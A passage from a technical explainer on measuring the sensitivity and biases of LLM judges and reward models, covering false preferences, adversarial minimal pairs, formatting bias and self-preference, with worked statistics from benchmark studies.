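The contrast result may exaggerate the models' disadvantage. People looked for a flicker as the image changed, which may be easier to notice than a difference between two separate pictures. Answers to a yes-or-no question also depend on both sensitivity and willingness to say yes. Separating the two requires trials with identical images, which the stepwise procedure lacks. Wording can also affect the answers, so *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gave every model the same 25 versions of its question.

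A forced choice between two stimuli makes bias easier to isolate. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, July 2026) tested models on pairs of noise patches that differed in contrast, and on pairs of circles, one above the other, that differed in size. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a strong bias against answering "below" in the size task. When the circles were equal, it chose the lower one about 12.5 per cent of the time. The lower circle had to be about 6 per cent wider for the model to choose it half the time, which is a point of subjective equality of 0.080 on a logarithmic scale where 1 means that the lower circle's radius is twice the upper one's.

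Those two figures also give the slope, because the log-odds of 12.5 per cent are −1.95. Dividing 1.95 by 0.080 gives a slope of about 24 and a JND of 0.045, or about 3 per cent of the radius. The model could therefore detect quite small differences in size, but its bias was nearly twice its JND. The bias may have been related to the word "below" as much as to the position, because the size task always used the same two words, whereas in the contrast task Kumaran and colleagues swapped the letters that stood for left and right.

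The log-odds between the two answers also rose roughly linearly with the difference in the images. This supports the assumption, at least for these simple images, that the latent margin is a fixed slope multiplied by the gap.

### Why is text quality harder to scale than contrast?

Another of Kumaran and colleagues' tasks shows that an exact scale isn't enough. They asked Qwen which of two cities had more people and measured the difference by the ratio of the populations. The model was right only 61.8 per cent of the time. The slope was 0.90 for each doubling of the ratio, which would put the JND at a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. The model isn't given the populations, so it must rely on what it learned about each city, which may be only loosely related to the true figures.

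An experimenter can change the contrast of an image patch while keeping its size and position fixed, but improving an answer usually changes its length and wording too. Equal steps in quality are also hard to define. Omitting a safety warning and omitting an example may each make an answer fail one criterion, yet a judge may reasonably care much more about the warning. Two different answers with the same score may not be equally good, so even a quality gap of zero is uncertain.

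Errors in the scale make a judge seem less sensitive than it is. For example, a judge with a JND of half a point might compare pairs of answers that raters have scored one point apart. If the true difference is zero in half of these pairs and two points in the rest, the judge will pick the higher-rated answer 50 per cent of the time in the equal pairs and 98.8 per cent of the time in the others. The average is 74 per cent, so the judge's JND will appear to be about a full point.

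### Ladders of answers

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) built a text scale with clearer steps in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. Each of their ten tasks has five requirements, and each answer on a ladder meets all the requirements that the answer below it meets, plus one more. An answer that meets three requirements is therefore better on the checklist than one on the same ladder that meets two, however the requirements are weighted. They also made 60 pairs of differently worded answers that meet exactly the same requirements. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

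When the better answer met one more requirement than the other, Llama-3.1-8B picked it 61 per cent of the time, Qwen2.5-14B 100 per cent and Qwen2.5-32B 94 per cent. All three reached 100 per cent when it met five more. A gap of one requirement was too large to show the smallest difference the two Qwen judges can detect. Finding that would require smaller gaps, perhaps using requirements that an answer meets only partly.

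Ties count as misses here, so these percentages can't be compared directly with those from a forced choice. Suppose a judge detects the difference in half the pairs. It will score 75 per cent overall if it has to guess on the rest, but only 50 per cent if it declares them ties.

The pairs with equal checklists show what the judges do when the measured gap is zero. Any preference between them counts as a false preference, which Usami and colleagues divide into three kinds. In a stable preference, the same answer wins in both orders. In a positional one, the same position wins both times. In a one-sided one, the judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other. The overall rate is

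false preference rate = stable + positional + ½ × one-sided

where each term is a share of the pairs. One-sided pairs count half because only one of their two verdicts is a false preference.

| Judge | Stable | Positional | One-sided | Tie in both orders | False preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 25.8% |

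The first two judges have almost the same rate for different reasons. Llama nearly always chose by position, which probably also explains its low score at a gap of one. When each pair appears in both orders, a judge that chooses by position gets half of its verdicts right, so a score of 61 per cent could mean that the judge chose by content in only about 22 per cent of pairs.

Qwen2.5-14B had 27 stable preferences. These may have no systematic cause, since a judge that chose at random each time would produce about 30 stable and 30 positional pairs. They might also reflect a quality outside the checklist. If some answers were better written, for example, preferring them would not be a mistake in the ordinary sense.

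### Exact copies as a zero point

Using exact copies removes any doubt about whether two answers are equally good. Usami and colleagues call a preference between two identical texts "dark current", after the small current a light sensor produces even when no light reaches it. All three judges declared a tie on all 40 trials with copies of an ordinary answer. But Llama picked a winner on all 80 trials with blank answers, so pooling the two sets of trials would have given it a false preference rate of 67 per cent.

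But copies are easy to recognise, as Gondara and colleagues' results suggested. Llama always declared a tie between two copies of an ordinary answer, but never between differently worded answers with equal checklists.

Computer programs allow a more demanding test with no difference in quality, because two programs can look different and still do exactly the same thing. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 such pairs and checked them on every permitted input. Three newer judges declared a tie on every pair in both orders. Two of them, a Qwen3.8 model and gpt-oss-120b, also picked a correct program over a faulty one at least 95 per cent of the time. However, the programs were short and simple, and there is no equivalent of running the code to check whether two essays are equally good.

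### Does a stricter prompt make a judge less sensitive?

An evaluator can reduce false preferences by telling the judge to pick a winner only when the difference is material. With this stricter prompt, Qwen2.5-32B's false preference rate on the 60 equal pairs fell from 25.8 per cent to zero, but its success rate on pairs that differed by one requirement also fell, from 94 to 50 per cent. The additional misses were ties. The judge might have detected differences just as well but required a larger one to pick a winner, or it might have become worse at detecting them.

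A simple version of signal detection theory shows why two points can't settle this. Suppose the judge's impression of a difference varies with a standard deviation of 1, and it names a winner only if the impression exceeds a threshold in either direction. With the neutral prompt, the false preference rate implies a threshold of 1.13. Success in 94 per cent of one-requirement pairs then implies an average impression of 2.69 for that gap. With the strict prompt, success in half of those pairs implies that the threshold equals the average impression, which may no longer be 2.69.

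Seeing no false preferences in 120 verdicts on equal pairs rules out a large loss of sensitivity but not a moderate one. If the average is still 2.69, the judge should give about one false preference, so seeing none is unsurprising. If the judge has become less sensitive and the average has dropped to 2.4, it should give about two, but it would still give none about one time in seven. An average of 4 would also fit the result.

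To distinguish these cases, the evaluator has to test several gaps with each prompt, ideally ones small enough that the judge sometimes fails with both. The evaluator also has to show that any difference in slope is smaller than a limit set in advance. A statistical test that finds no difference is not enough, because a small test can miss a real one. Usami and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that the strict prompt had changed the threshold without reducing resolution.

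They then tried both prompts on 102 items from RewardBench 2, a public collection of answers labelled as better or worse. Each better answer appeared once beside an exact copy of itself and once beside a worse answer of similar length. Usami and colleagues required convincing evidence that the judge preferred one copy to the other less than 5 per cent of the time, and that it picked the better answer at least 75 per cent of the time. Neither judge showed any preference between copies with either prompt, which puts the upper limit on that rate at 2.9 per cent. On the pairs with a better answer, both judges met the requirement with the neutral prompt and missed it with the strict one:

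| Judge and prompt | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy (lower limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 82.4% (77.9%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 58.8% (53.9%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 | 87.3% (83.3%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | 79.4% (74.5%) |

Qwen3.6 missed by only half a percentage point, so its result is weak evidence for or against strict prompts. The types of error are more informative. With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5 declared many more ties and made fewer than half as many wrong choices, as expected if its threshold had risen. Qwen3.6 also declared more ties, but its wrong choices rose from 23 to 28. A higher threshold alone can't cause that increase, though it may be due to chance.

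A uniform rise in the threshold doesn't fit even Qwen2.5's results well. Its accuracy fell from 87 to 46 per cent with the options in one order, but only from 78 to 72 per cent in the other. The strict prompt seems to have changed how the judge responded to position, unless something else changed during testing.

When Usami and colleagues reran the items on Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, both models met the accuracy requirement with both prompts. But with the neutral prompt, gpt-oss preferred one copy to the other twice in 102 trials, too often to show that its true rate was below 5 per cent. In a further test on 485 new items, a Qwen3.5 judge met both requirements overall, but with the strict prompt it picked the better answer only 38 per cent of the time on items about following precise instructions. A single threshold for a judge can therefore be misleading if the judge's sensitivity varies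 between kinds of task.

### Separating slope from crossing point

FlipAct (Dong and colleagues, October 2026) has more points on the curve. It tests whether models would use a tool in a given situation, where each tool moves the situation up to three steps towards normal or away from it. Dong and colleagues fitted the same logistic curve to the share of yes answers, with g as the number of steps gained. The slope measures how well a model distinguishes helpful tools from harmful ones, and τ measures how much a tool must help before the model is as likely to say yes as no.

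Two versions of Mistral-Small-24B, released in January and June 2025, had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. According to the fitted curves, the older version needed an improvement of more than two steps to accept a tool, while the newer one would accept a tool that made things slightly worse. Models can differ in this way and still have similar accuracy scores. On When2Call, another test of when to use tools, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), although the first rarely called a tool and the second called one on most questions.

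Some of the apparent caution is a preference for the word "no". Dong and colleagues also asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant using it. A preference for "no" raises the crossing point with the original wording and lowers it by the same amount with the reversed wording, so averaging the two crossing points cancels the preference. For three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, this preference shifted the crossing point by three to four steps, and the threshold after averaging was within one step of zero. The other 12 models tested this way were still cautious after averaging.

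In 9 of the 21 models with the most reliable crossing points, the share of yes answers never reached one half even for the most helpful tools, so the crossing point is an extrapolation. Dong and colleagues use only its sign and rank. JNDs calculated from the slopes would be even less reliable. For Qwen3, slopes of 0.34 at 4 billion parameters and 0.58 at 32 billion would give JNDs of 3.2 and 1.9 steps, but the models' answers hardly depended on how much a tool helped, so the slope doesn't measure the smallest improvement that a model notices.

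Some experimental evidence also suggests that crossing points and sensitivity can change separately. Dong and colleagues shifted models' crossing points by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity, then trained the original models to imitate the altered ones. The trained models' crossing points also shifted, with no significant change in sensitivity. As with the strict prompt, the lack of a significant change does not show that sensitivity stayed the same.

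### One pair or a whole benchmark?

A judge's JND concerns a single pair of answers. Evaluators often want to know something else, which is whether one AI system writes better answers than another on average. The number of prompts this takes depends on how often each system wins as well as on the judge. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *The Resolution Blind Spot*, calculate it for a judge that compares two systems' answers in both orders. Let Δ be the better system's win rate minus one half, and η the share of prompts on which the judge ties or contradicts itself. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, the number of prompts is roughly

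N ≈ [(0.98 + 0.84√(0.25 − Δ²)) / Δ]² / (1 − η)

If a fifth of the prompts give no clear verdict, distinguishing a 60 per cent win rate from an even split takes 249 prompts. A 55 per cent win rate takes 983, and a 53 per cent win rate takes 2,737, or 5,474 verdicts. Systems of similar quality also produce fewer usable verdicts. In Zhang and Fan's seven comparisons, position flips rose from about 12 per cent when one system was clearly ahead to as much as 21.5 per cent when the two were nearly level.

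A more sensitive judge reduces the number of prompts needed, but the number stays large when each system wins on many of the prompts. Suppose one system gives the better answer on 60 per cent of prompts. A judge that always recognises the better answer will report a 60 per cent win rate for that system, while one that recognises it 65 per cent of the time will report 53 per cent (0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35). With the same share of unclear verdicts, the weaker judge needs about 11 times as many prompts to detect the difference. Extra prompts reduce only random error. If the judge favours long answers and one system writes longer ones, a larger test will make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

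Zhang and Fan began studying this problem after discarding a model they now think was better. They had adapted Qwen2.5-7B to teach computer science in Chinese, and compared a new version with the one in use on 144 prompts. The judge gave each version 61 wins. A test of that size could reliably detect only a lead of about 13 points, and had a 16 per cent chance of detecting a lead of 5. On 1,359 multiple-choice questions, the new version later scored 70.8 per cent against 67.9 for the old one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This doesn't prove that the judge missed a difference, because the multiple-choice questions tested knowledge while the judge compared written explanations, which may have been equally good.

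## What do adversarial minimal pairs test?

Usami and colleagues' ladders of answers varied how many requirements each answer met. This is one kind of minimal pair, in which the experimenter changes a single fact or requirement to make one answer slightly better. Researchers also use the term for pairs that have the same content but differ in surface features, such as formatting or tone. An adversarial minimal pair combines the two changes so that the answer with the better content looks worse.

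### One example in four versions

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer explains in one sentence that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes it wrong. A third version keeps the error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The paper reports one reward model's scores for these three versions. The fourth score below is based on the assumption that the effects of content and length are additive.

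| | Short | Longer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.48 | 4.67 (predicted) |
| Wrong | 4.47 | 4.66 |

Reading down a column shows how much the error lowers the score, and reading across a row shows how much the extra clause raises it. The error lowered the score by 0.01 and the clause raised it by 0.19, so in the adversarial pair the longer wrong answer scored 0.18 higher than the short correct one. That result alone can't show whether the model missed the error or detected it and gave more weight to length. The short column shows that the model largely missed the error, because it scored the correct and wrong answers almost the same even when they were the same length.

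With many pairs, an evaluator can compare accuracy when the cue is on the better answer, when both answers have the same style, and when the cue is on the worse answer. In the additive model, these accuracies are s(m + b), s(m) and s(m − b), where m is the latent margin and b is the bias shift.

| Judge | Cue on better answer | Same style | Cue on worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the difference, ignores style (m = 2, b = 0) | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
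| Detects the difference, favours style (m = 2, b = 2) | 98.2% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Misses the difference, ignores style (m = 0, b = 0) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Misses the difference, favours style (m = 0, b = 2) | 88.1% | 50.0% | 11.9% |

A judge that detects the difference but favours style gets 50 per cent on the adversarial pairs, as does a judge that detects nothing, so only the other two columns distinguish them.

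### From grammar tests to LLMBar

Linguists have long used minimal pairs such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table" to isolate a single rule of grammar. BLiMP, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020, contains 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs and tests whether a language model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the same year, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, for which experts make small edits to existing test questions, usually in ways that change the correct answer. Models that had relied on shortcuts did worse on the edited questions, by up to 25 per cent.

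In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of answers. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the worse answer has superficial qualities that can make it look better. For the largest adversarial group, they matched each instruction with a similar one that asked for something different. The better answer is a weaker model's response to the original instruction. The worse answer is a more polished response to the similar instruction, usually from a stronger model. They wrote other pairs by hand, including one about what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The better answer says only that there was an independence referendum, while the worse one describes the region and its politics at length without mentioning the vote.

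Zeng and colleagues then showed the candidate pairs to four judges based on ChatGPT, in both orders, and dropped any pair on which most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the rest by hand. Two experts agreed on 95 per cent of a sample of 60 adversarial pairs.

| Judge, plain prompt | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0% | 60.7% |
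| LLaMA-2-70B | 77.0% | 32.6% |
| ChatGPT | 79.0% | 32.0% |

Better prompts, including explicit rules and a reference answer, raised GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial pairs to 82.8 per cent. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that models fine-tuned for judging also did worse than chance on these pairs.

A judge can score well below 50 per cent only if it reacts to something in the answers, presumably their polish in this case. Falcon-180B, when told to reason first, scored higher than ChatGPT, at 50.4 per cent, but it was mostly choosing by position, since it gave the same verdict in both orders on only 11.5 per cent of the adversarial pairs. LLMBar has no versions of these pairs in which both answers share a style, so its results can't show how many of a judge's errors came from missing the difference in quality.

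### RM-Bench separates the two causes

RM-Bench includes the missing comparisons. For each of 1,327 prompts, Liu and colleagues produced a correct and a wrong answer in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type). A reward model scores all six versions, which gives nine comparisons between a correct and a wrong answer. "Easy" accuracy covers the comparisons where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" accuracy covers those where the styles match, and "hard" accuracy covers those where the wrong answer is more elaborate. *AdaJudge* (2026) still uses these three measures.

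The last two columns below estimate the margin and the shift from the easy and hard figures.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | m | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.6 | −0.3 |

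These estimates predict normal accuracy to within four points for all four models, which supports the additive model. Skywork and Nemotron have almost the same overall accuracy (70.1 and 69.5 per cent), although style affected Skywork's choices nearly twice as much. SOLAR slightly favoured the plainer answer, which gave it the best hard score in the table even though its margin was the smallest.

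Liu and colleagues point out that Skywork's 46.6 per cent is worse than random guessing. But Skywork was right three-quarters of the time when the styles matched, so it wasn't guessing. On programming questions, it seems to have missed most of the errors and chosen largely by style, since its accuracy was only 54.5 per cent over all nine comparisons and 30.7 per cent on the hard ones.

### RewardBench 2

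The first RewardBench (2024) reused LLMBar's adversarial pairs. It soon became a poor guide to which reward models were best. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when developers used the models in training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original benchmark with 1,865 new cases, most of which have one correct answer and three wrong ones. The Focus subset follows LLMBar by using slightly altered prompts to produce off-topic answers. In the subset on precise instructions, the correct answer meets a requirement such as avoiding the letter u, and the other three break it. Malik and colleagues checked that meeting the requirement had not made the answer worse in other ways. A small Ties subset has questions with many correct answers, such as a request to name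 a colour of the rainbow.

| Model | Average | Focus | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 98.4% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 80.5% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5% | 86.2% | 41.9% |

The best reward model of mid-2025 scored close to the maximum on the subset modelled on LLMBar. This score is weaker evidence than it seems that style doesn't sway the model, because Malik and colleagues describe making the wrong answers off-topic, not more polished.

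The scores on precise instructions are lower than they would be in a two-way test, because guessing among four answers gives 25 per cent rather than 50. If the three wrong answers are equally attractive, accuracy is e^m / (e^m + 3), where m is the log-odds of picking the right answer over any one wrong answer. A score of 66.3 per cent then corresponds to about 86 per cent against a single wrong answer, and 41.9 per cent to about 68 per cent. RewardBench 2 was still in use in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) gave judges all four answers at once in shuffled order and left out the Ties subset.

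### Formatting had the largest effect on most judges

For *Judging the Judges* (not the study of the same name by Shi and colleagues), Soumik (2026) built 225 pairs of answers with known correct verdicts. The correct verdict for 200 of them is a tie. Of these, 50 compare Markdown with plain prose that has the same content, 50 compare an answer with a padded version of itself, 50 contain identical answers, and 50 compare answers by Gemini and Claude. The other 25 pairs differ in quality because Soumik cut one answer to about 40 per cent of its length. He later added 150 pairs, including copies of the formatting pairs in reverse order, because the Markdown version had always come first.

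The first two columns give the share of verdicts favoring the Markdown or longer answer minus the share favoring the other answer, so zero means no preference.

| Judge | Markdown | Longer answer | Complete answer preferred to cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 88% |
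| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Formatting had the largest effect on every judge except Llama. Soumik attributes this to bias rather than better readability, because two people chose the Markdown version only 57 per cent of the time on 30 of the pairs, while four of the judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. Two people are too few to settle the matter, and they agreed on only 53 per cent of the pairs. The judges' preference was also strongest for mathematics and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, as one might expect if Markdown makes technical answers easier to follow.

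A strong preference between equally good answers need not cause many errors when one answer is better. Soumik also ran the judges on 200 LLMBar pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which favoured Markdown most, was the most accurate at 83.5 per cent, while GPT-4o, which favoured it least, was 73.4 per cent accurate. This may be partly because the polish in LLMBar takes many forms besides Markdown. A judge can also have a larger bias without making more errors if it prefers the better answers by a wide enough margin.

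### Counting only judgments that were correct before

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tried to separate bias from inability in another way. Their JudgeBiasBench covers twelve biases in four groups: surface qualities of an answer, context (such as a claimed majority opinion), answer order, and statements of the writer's gender or race. It starts from pairs of answers that people have already compared. To test a surface quality, a language model adds it to the worse answer and removes it from the better one. The score is the share of originally correct judgments that become wrong, so errors on pairs the judge already got wrong don't count as bias.

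Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 10.2 per cent of its correct judgments, DeepSeek-R1 11.8 per cent and GPT-3.5 Turbo 35.2 per cent. Prometheus-7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, reversed 42.4 per cent.

Counting only correct judgments changes which quality gaps the test covers. Suppose a third of the pairs have a latent margin of −2, a third 0 and a third 2. If the judge picks the better answer in 12, 50 and 88 per cent of these groups respectively, they make up 8, 33 and 59 per cent of its correct judgments, and the average margin rises from 0 to about 1. Each judge is also scored on a different set of pairs, and a more capable judge's set includes some difficult pairs that a weaker judge got wrong.

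Random variation also inflates the score. In the same example, a cue with no effect would appear to reverse 31 per cent of the correct judgments, because of the regression to the mean described earlier. Counting changes in both directions helps separate the cue's effect from this randomness. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 judgments from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, so the cue clearly swayed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of about two percentage points of accuracy. The cue still had some effect on Claude, but much of Claude's 10.2 per cent probably comes from randomness or from edits that changed the answers in other ways.

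The benchmark's quality check may also have removed close pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the edited pairs again, and Zhou and colleagues dropped those where its choice differed from the original human preference. This makes sense for rewritten answers, but adding the writer's race hardly changes an answer's quality, and only 297 of the 500 race pairs passed. On the others, either Gemini's choice differed from the human label even without the cue, or the cue changed its choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy without cues was 79 to 95 per cent on the filtered sets and 74 per cent on the unfiltered majority-opinion set, which also suggests that the filter kept easier pairs.

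Zhou and colleagues' most useful comparison is between two reward models that were both about 83 per cent accurate before the edits. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B reversed 11.4 per cent of its correct judgments and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 reversed 23.3 per cent. The cues reduced the better answer's average lead by similar amounts, from 9.15 to 8.54 for Skywork and from 1.44 to 0.92 for the other model. If the two score scales are comparable, the models were about equally biased, and Skywork reversed fewer judgments because its margins were much wider. If they aren't, we know only that the cues removed 7 per cent of the lead for Skywork and 36 per cent for the other model.

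The score can also reward a bias in the opposite direction. Zhou and colleagues trained a reward model on examples in which wrong answers carried the cues, and it then reversed only 12.2 per cent of its correct judgments, compared with 33.3 per cent after ordinary training. But its accuracy rose from 75.5 per cent without the cues to 80.5 per cent with them. If it had learned to ignore the cues, its accuracy should have stayed about the same, so it may have learned to penalise answers that carry them. Putting the cues on the better answers would test this, but JudgeBiasBench never does so.

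### Searching for new biases automatically

Evaluators can only test for biases they have thought of. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automate the search, starting from a list of seven known biases:

1. A "teacher" model rewrites wrong answers to include a known bias.
2. The judge under test compares each rewritten answer with the correct one and explains its verdict.
3. When the verdict is wrong, the judge has to explain its reasoning further, and the teacher looks for new biases in the explanation.
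4. The teacher merges duplicates and rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench to include each new candidate.
5. A candidate joins the list if it raises the judge's error rate, and the cycle repeats up to four times.

For each of seven small judges, this found 14 to 48 biases, such as a preference for novel information or for exact matches with a source. The confirmed biases raised error rates by 6.9 points on average.

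The number of biases is probably too high, because any increase in errors confirms one. For Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing" was confirmed when the error rate rose from 36.7 to 37.1 per cent, but later runs on the unedited answers also gave 37.1 per cent. The list for the same model contains both "educational value bias" and "educational bias", which may be the same bias counted twice.

Length may also explain more of the effect than Lai and colleagues allow. In a separate check on two judges, the rewritten answers raised error rates by about 21 points. Cutting them back to their original length reduced the rise to about 2. Lai and colleagues conclude from the remaining increase that length is not the main cause. But most of the increase disappeared, either because length had caused it or because the cuts damaged the incorrect answers.

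They also used the method to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten biased versions of each of JudgeBench's 620 pairs and kept those on which Qwen3-32B chose the wrong answer whichever order the two answers appeared in. After manual checks, 1,178 of the 6,200 versions remained. GPT-4o's error rate was 74.7 per cent on these, compared with 36.7 per cent on the original benchmark. Across five judges, the error rate rose by an average of 25.9 percentage points.

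Selection could produce a rise like that without any bias. Suppose the filtering model gets 30 per cent of the original pairs wrong, and another judge gets 60 per cent of those wrong and 20 per cent of the rest. The second judge's overall error rate is 32 per cent. If the evaluator keeps only the pairs that the filtering model got wrong, the second judge's error rate rises to 60 per cent, even though no cue has been added. A fairer baseline would be each judge's error rate on the unedited originals of the 1,178 selected versions.

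Pairs chosen in this way can still reveal real weaknesses. LLaMA-2-70B was not used in LLMBar's filtering but did almost as badly on the adversarial pairs as ChatGPT, so the pairs were not hard only for the model used to select them. They show where judges fail, but an evaluator who wants to measure how often judges fail needs pairs selected without using any judge's mistakes.

### Does a small edit mean a small difference in quality?

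An edit meant to change only the surface can also change the substance. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a user writes "I want to argue with you", and the better answer offers a debate and asks for a topic. When the rewriting model improved the formatting of the worse answer, it produced a useful guide to arguing well, and the verification step discarded the pair. Two people later checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that the better answer was still better in 97. This suggests that the edits usually preserved the order of the answers, but the two people were not asked whether the quality gap had narrowed. An edit that halves the gap will cause more errors even if the judge ignores style.

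RM-Bench has a related problem. In its chat section, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens (words or parts of words) and the detailed ones average 351. The longer answers surely contain more information, so a preference for them is partly a preference for substance. One check is to make the same edit to both the correct and the incorrect answer. If the judge is as accurate as it was before the edit, the edit probably hasn't made the difference in content harder to detect. Asking people which of two correct answers in different styles is more useful would show whether the style itself has any value.

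A small edit can also make a large difference in quality. If the correct dose of a medicine is 5 milligrams, an answer of 50 differs by one character but could kill someone. In the Schrödinger example, changing one word makes the explanation wrong but lowered the reward model's score by only 0.01. Many adversarial minimal pairs probably have a wide quality gap and a narrow latent margin. The number of changed words measures neither, so an evaluator needs people or an answer key to determine how much worse the edited answer is, and same-style comparisons to determine how much of that difference the judge detects.

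## What do pairs of equal quality show about self-preference?

Self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own output, is hard to measure because researchers can't change who wrote an answer and keep its content the same, as they can when they edit its length or formatting. A strong model may choose its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used problems with checkable answers to see how often this is so. On mathematics problems that only one of two models had solved, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution, that solution was correct 96.6 per cent of the time.

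Comparing answers of equal quality rules out the explanation that a judge chooses its own answers because they are better. A judge with no self-preference should then choose its own answer about half the time. Two copies of the same answer would be equal in quality, but they would also have the same author, so evaluators have to find different answers that are equally good.

### A tolerance of a quarter of a point

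Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried this with 20 models. Each model answered 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Yang and colleagues averaged the scores and treated two answers to the same request as equal if they were within 0.25 points of each other. Each model then compared its own answers with equal answers from other models, seeing every pair in both orders. The bias measure is

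bias = own-choice rate − baseline

The own-choice rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both presentation orders. For the baseline, the judge compares equally good answers from two other models. Yang and colleagues designate one of them as the target and count how often the judge picks it in both orders.

A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones might also look neutral. To check for this, each model judged 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, and had to pick the higher-scoring answer at least 80 per cent of the time. These are some of the results:

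| Model | Own-choice rate | Baseline | Bias (points) | Correct on wide gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 30.7 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | 22.6 | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.4% | 41.5% | 9.0 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | 2.4 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. Thirteen of the 20 passed the wide-gap check. Six of these had a bias above 8 points, four had one below −8, and three were in between. With only 100 pairs, the check is imprecise. Gemma 3 27B passed with 81 per cent, while the 12B version failed with 78. (The paper also breaks the results down by task, but those figures don't fit the totals. One Qwen3 model has a bias of at least 34 points on each of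 three tasks that make up 86 per cent of the requests, but only 12.4 points overall.)

Yang and colleagues' baseline does not remove general preferences, such as a liking for long answers, though they intended it to. It counts each outside pair twice, with each answer as the target once. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, exactly one of those two entries adds to the baseline, so the baseline is always half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever style the judge likes. If the judge is equally consistent when one of the answers is its own, the bias is how often it picks its own answer, over both orders, minus 50 per cent. On that assumption, LongCat picked its own answer about 81 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 27 per cent.

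So the subtraction corrects for position flips but not for style. A judge that favours bulleted lists and uses more of them than other models would get a positive score even if authorship made no difference. Position bias can also hide a preference. Llama-3.2-3B gave consistent verdicts on only about 1.4 per cent of the outside pairs, so its score would probably have been close to zero however strongly it favoured its own answers.

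Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by telling judges to compare the answers on each of the five qualities before choosing. This cut the bias of four highly biased models by an average of 31.5 per cent. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9 per cent, so the average reduction for the other three was only about 10 to 19 per cent, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. The prompt printed in the paper allows only a single letter as output, so the judge never writes down the five comparisons.

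### What if the outside judges share a bias?

When GPT-5 and Gemini scored the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the tolerance for calling two answers equal. Random errors like these mostly cancel out over a thousand or more pairs, but two other kinds of error don't.

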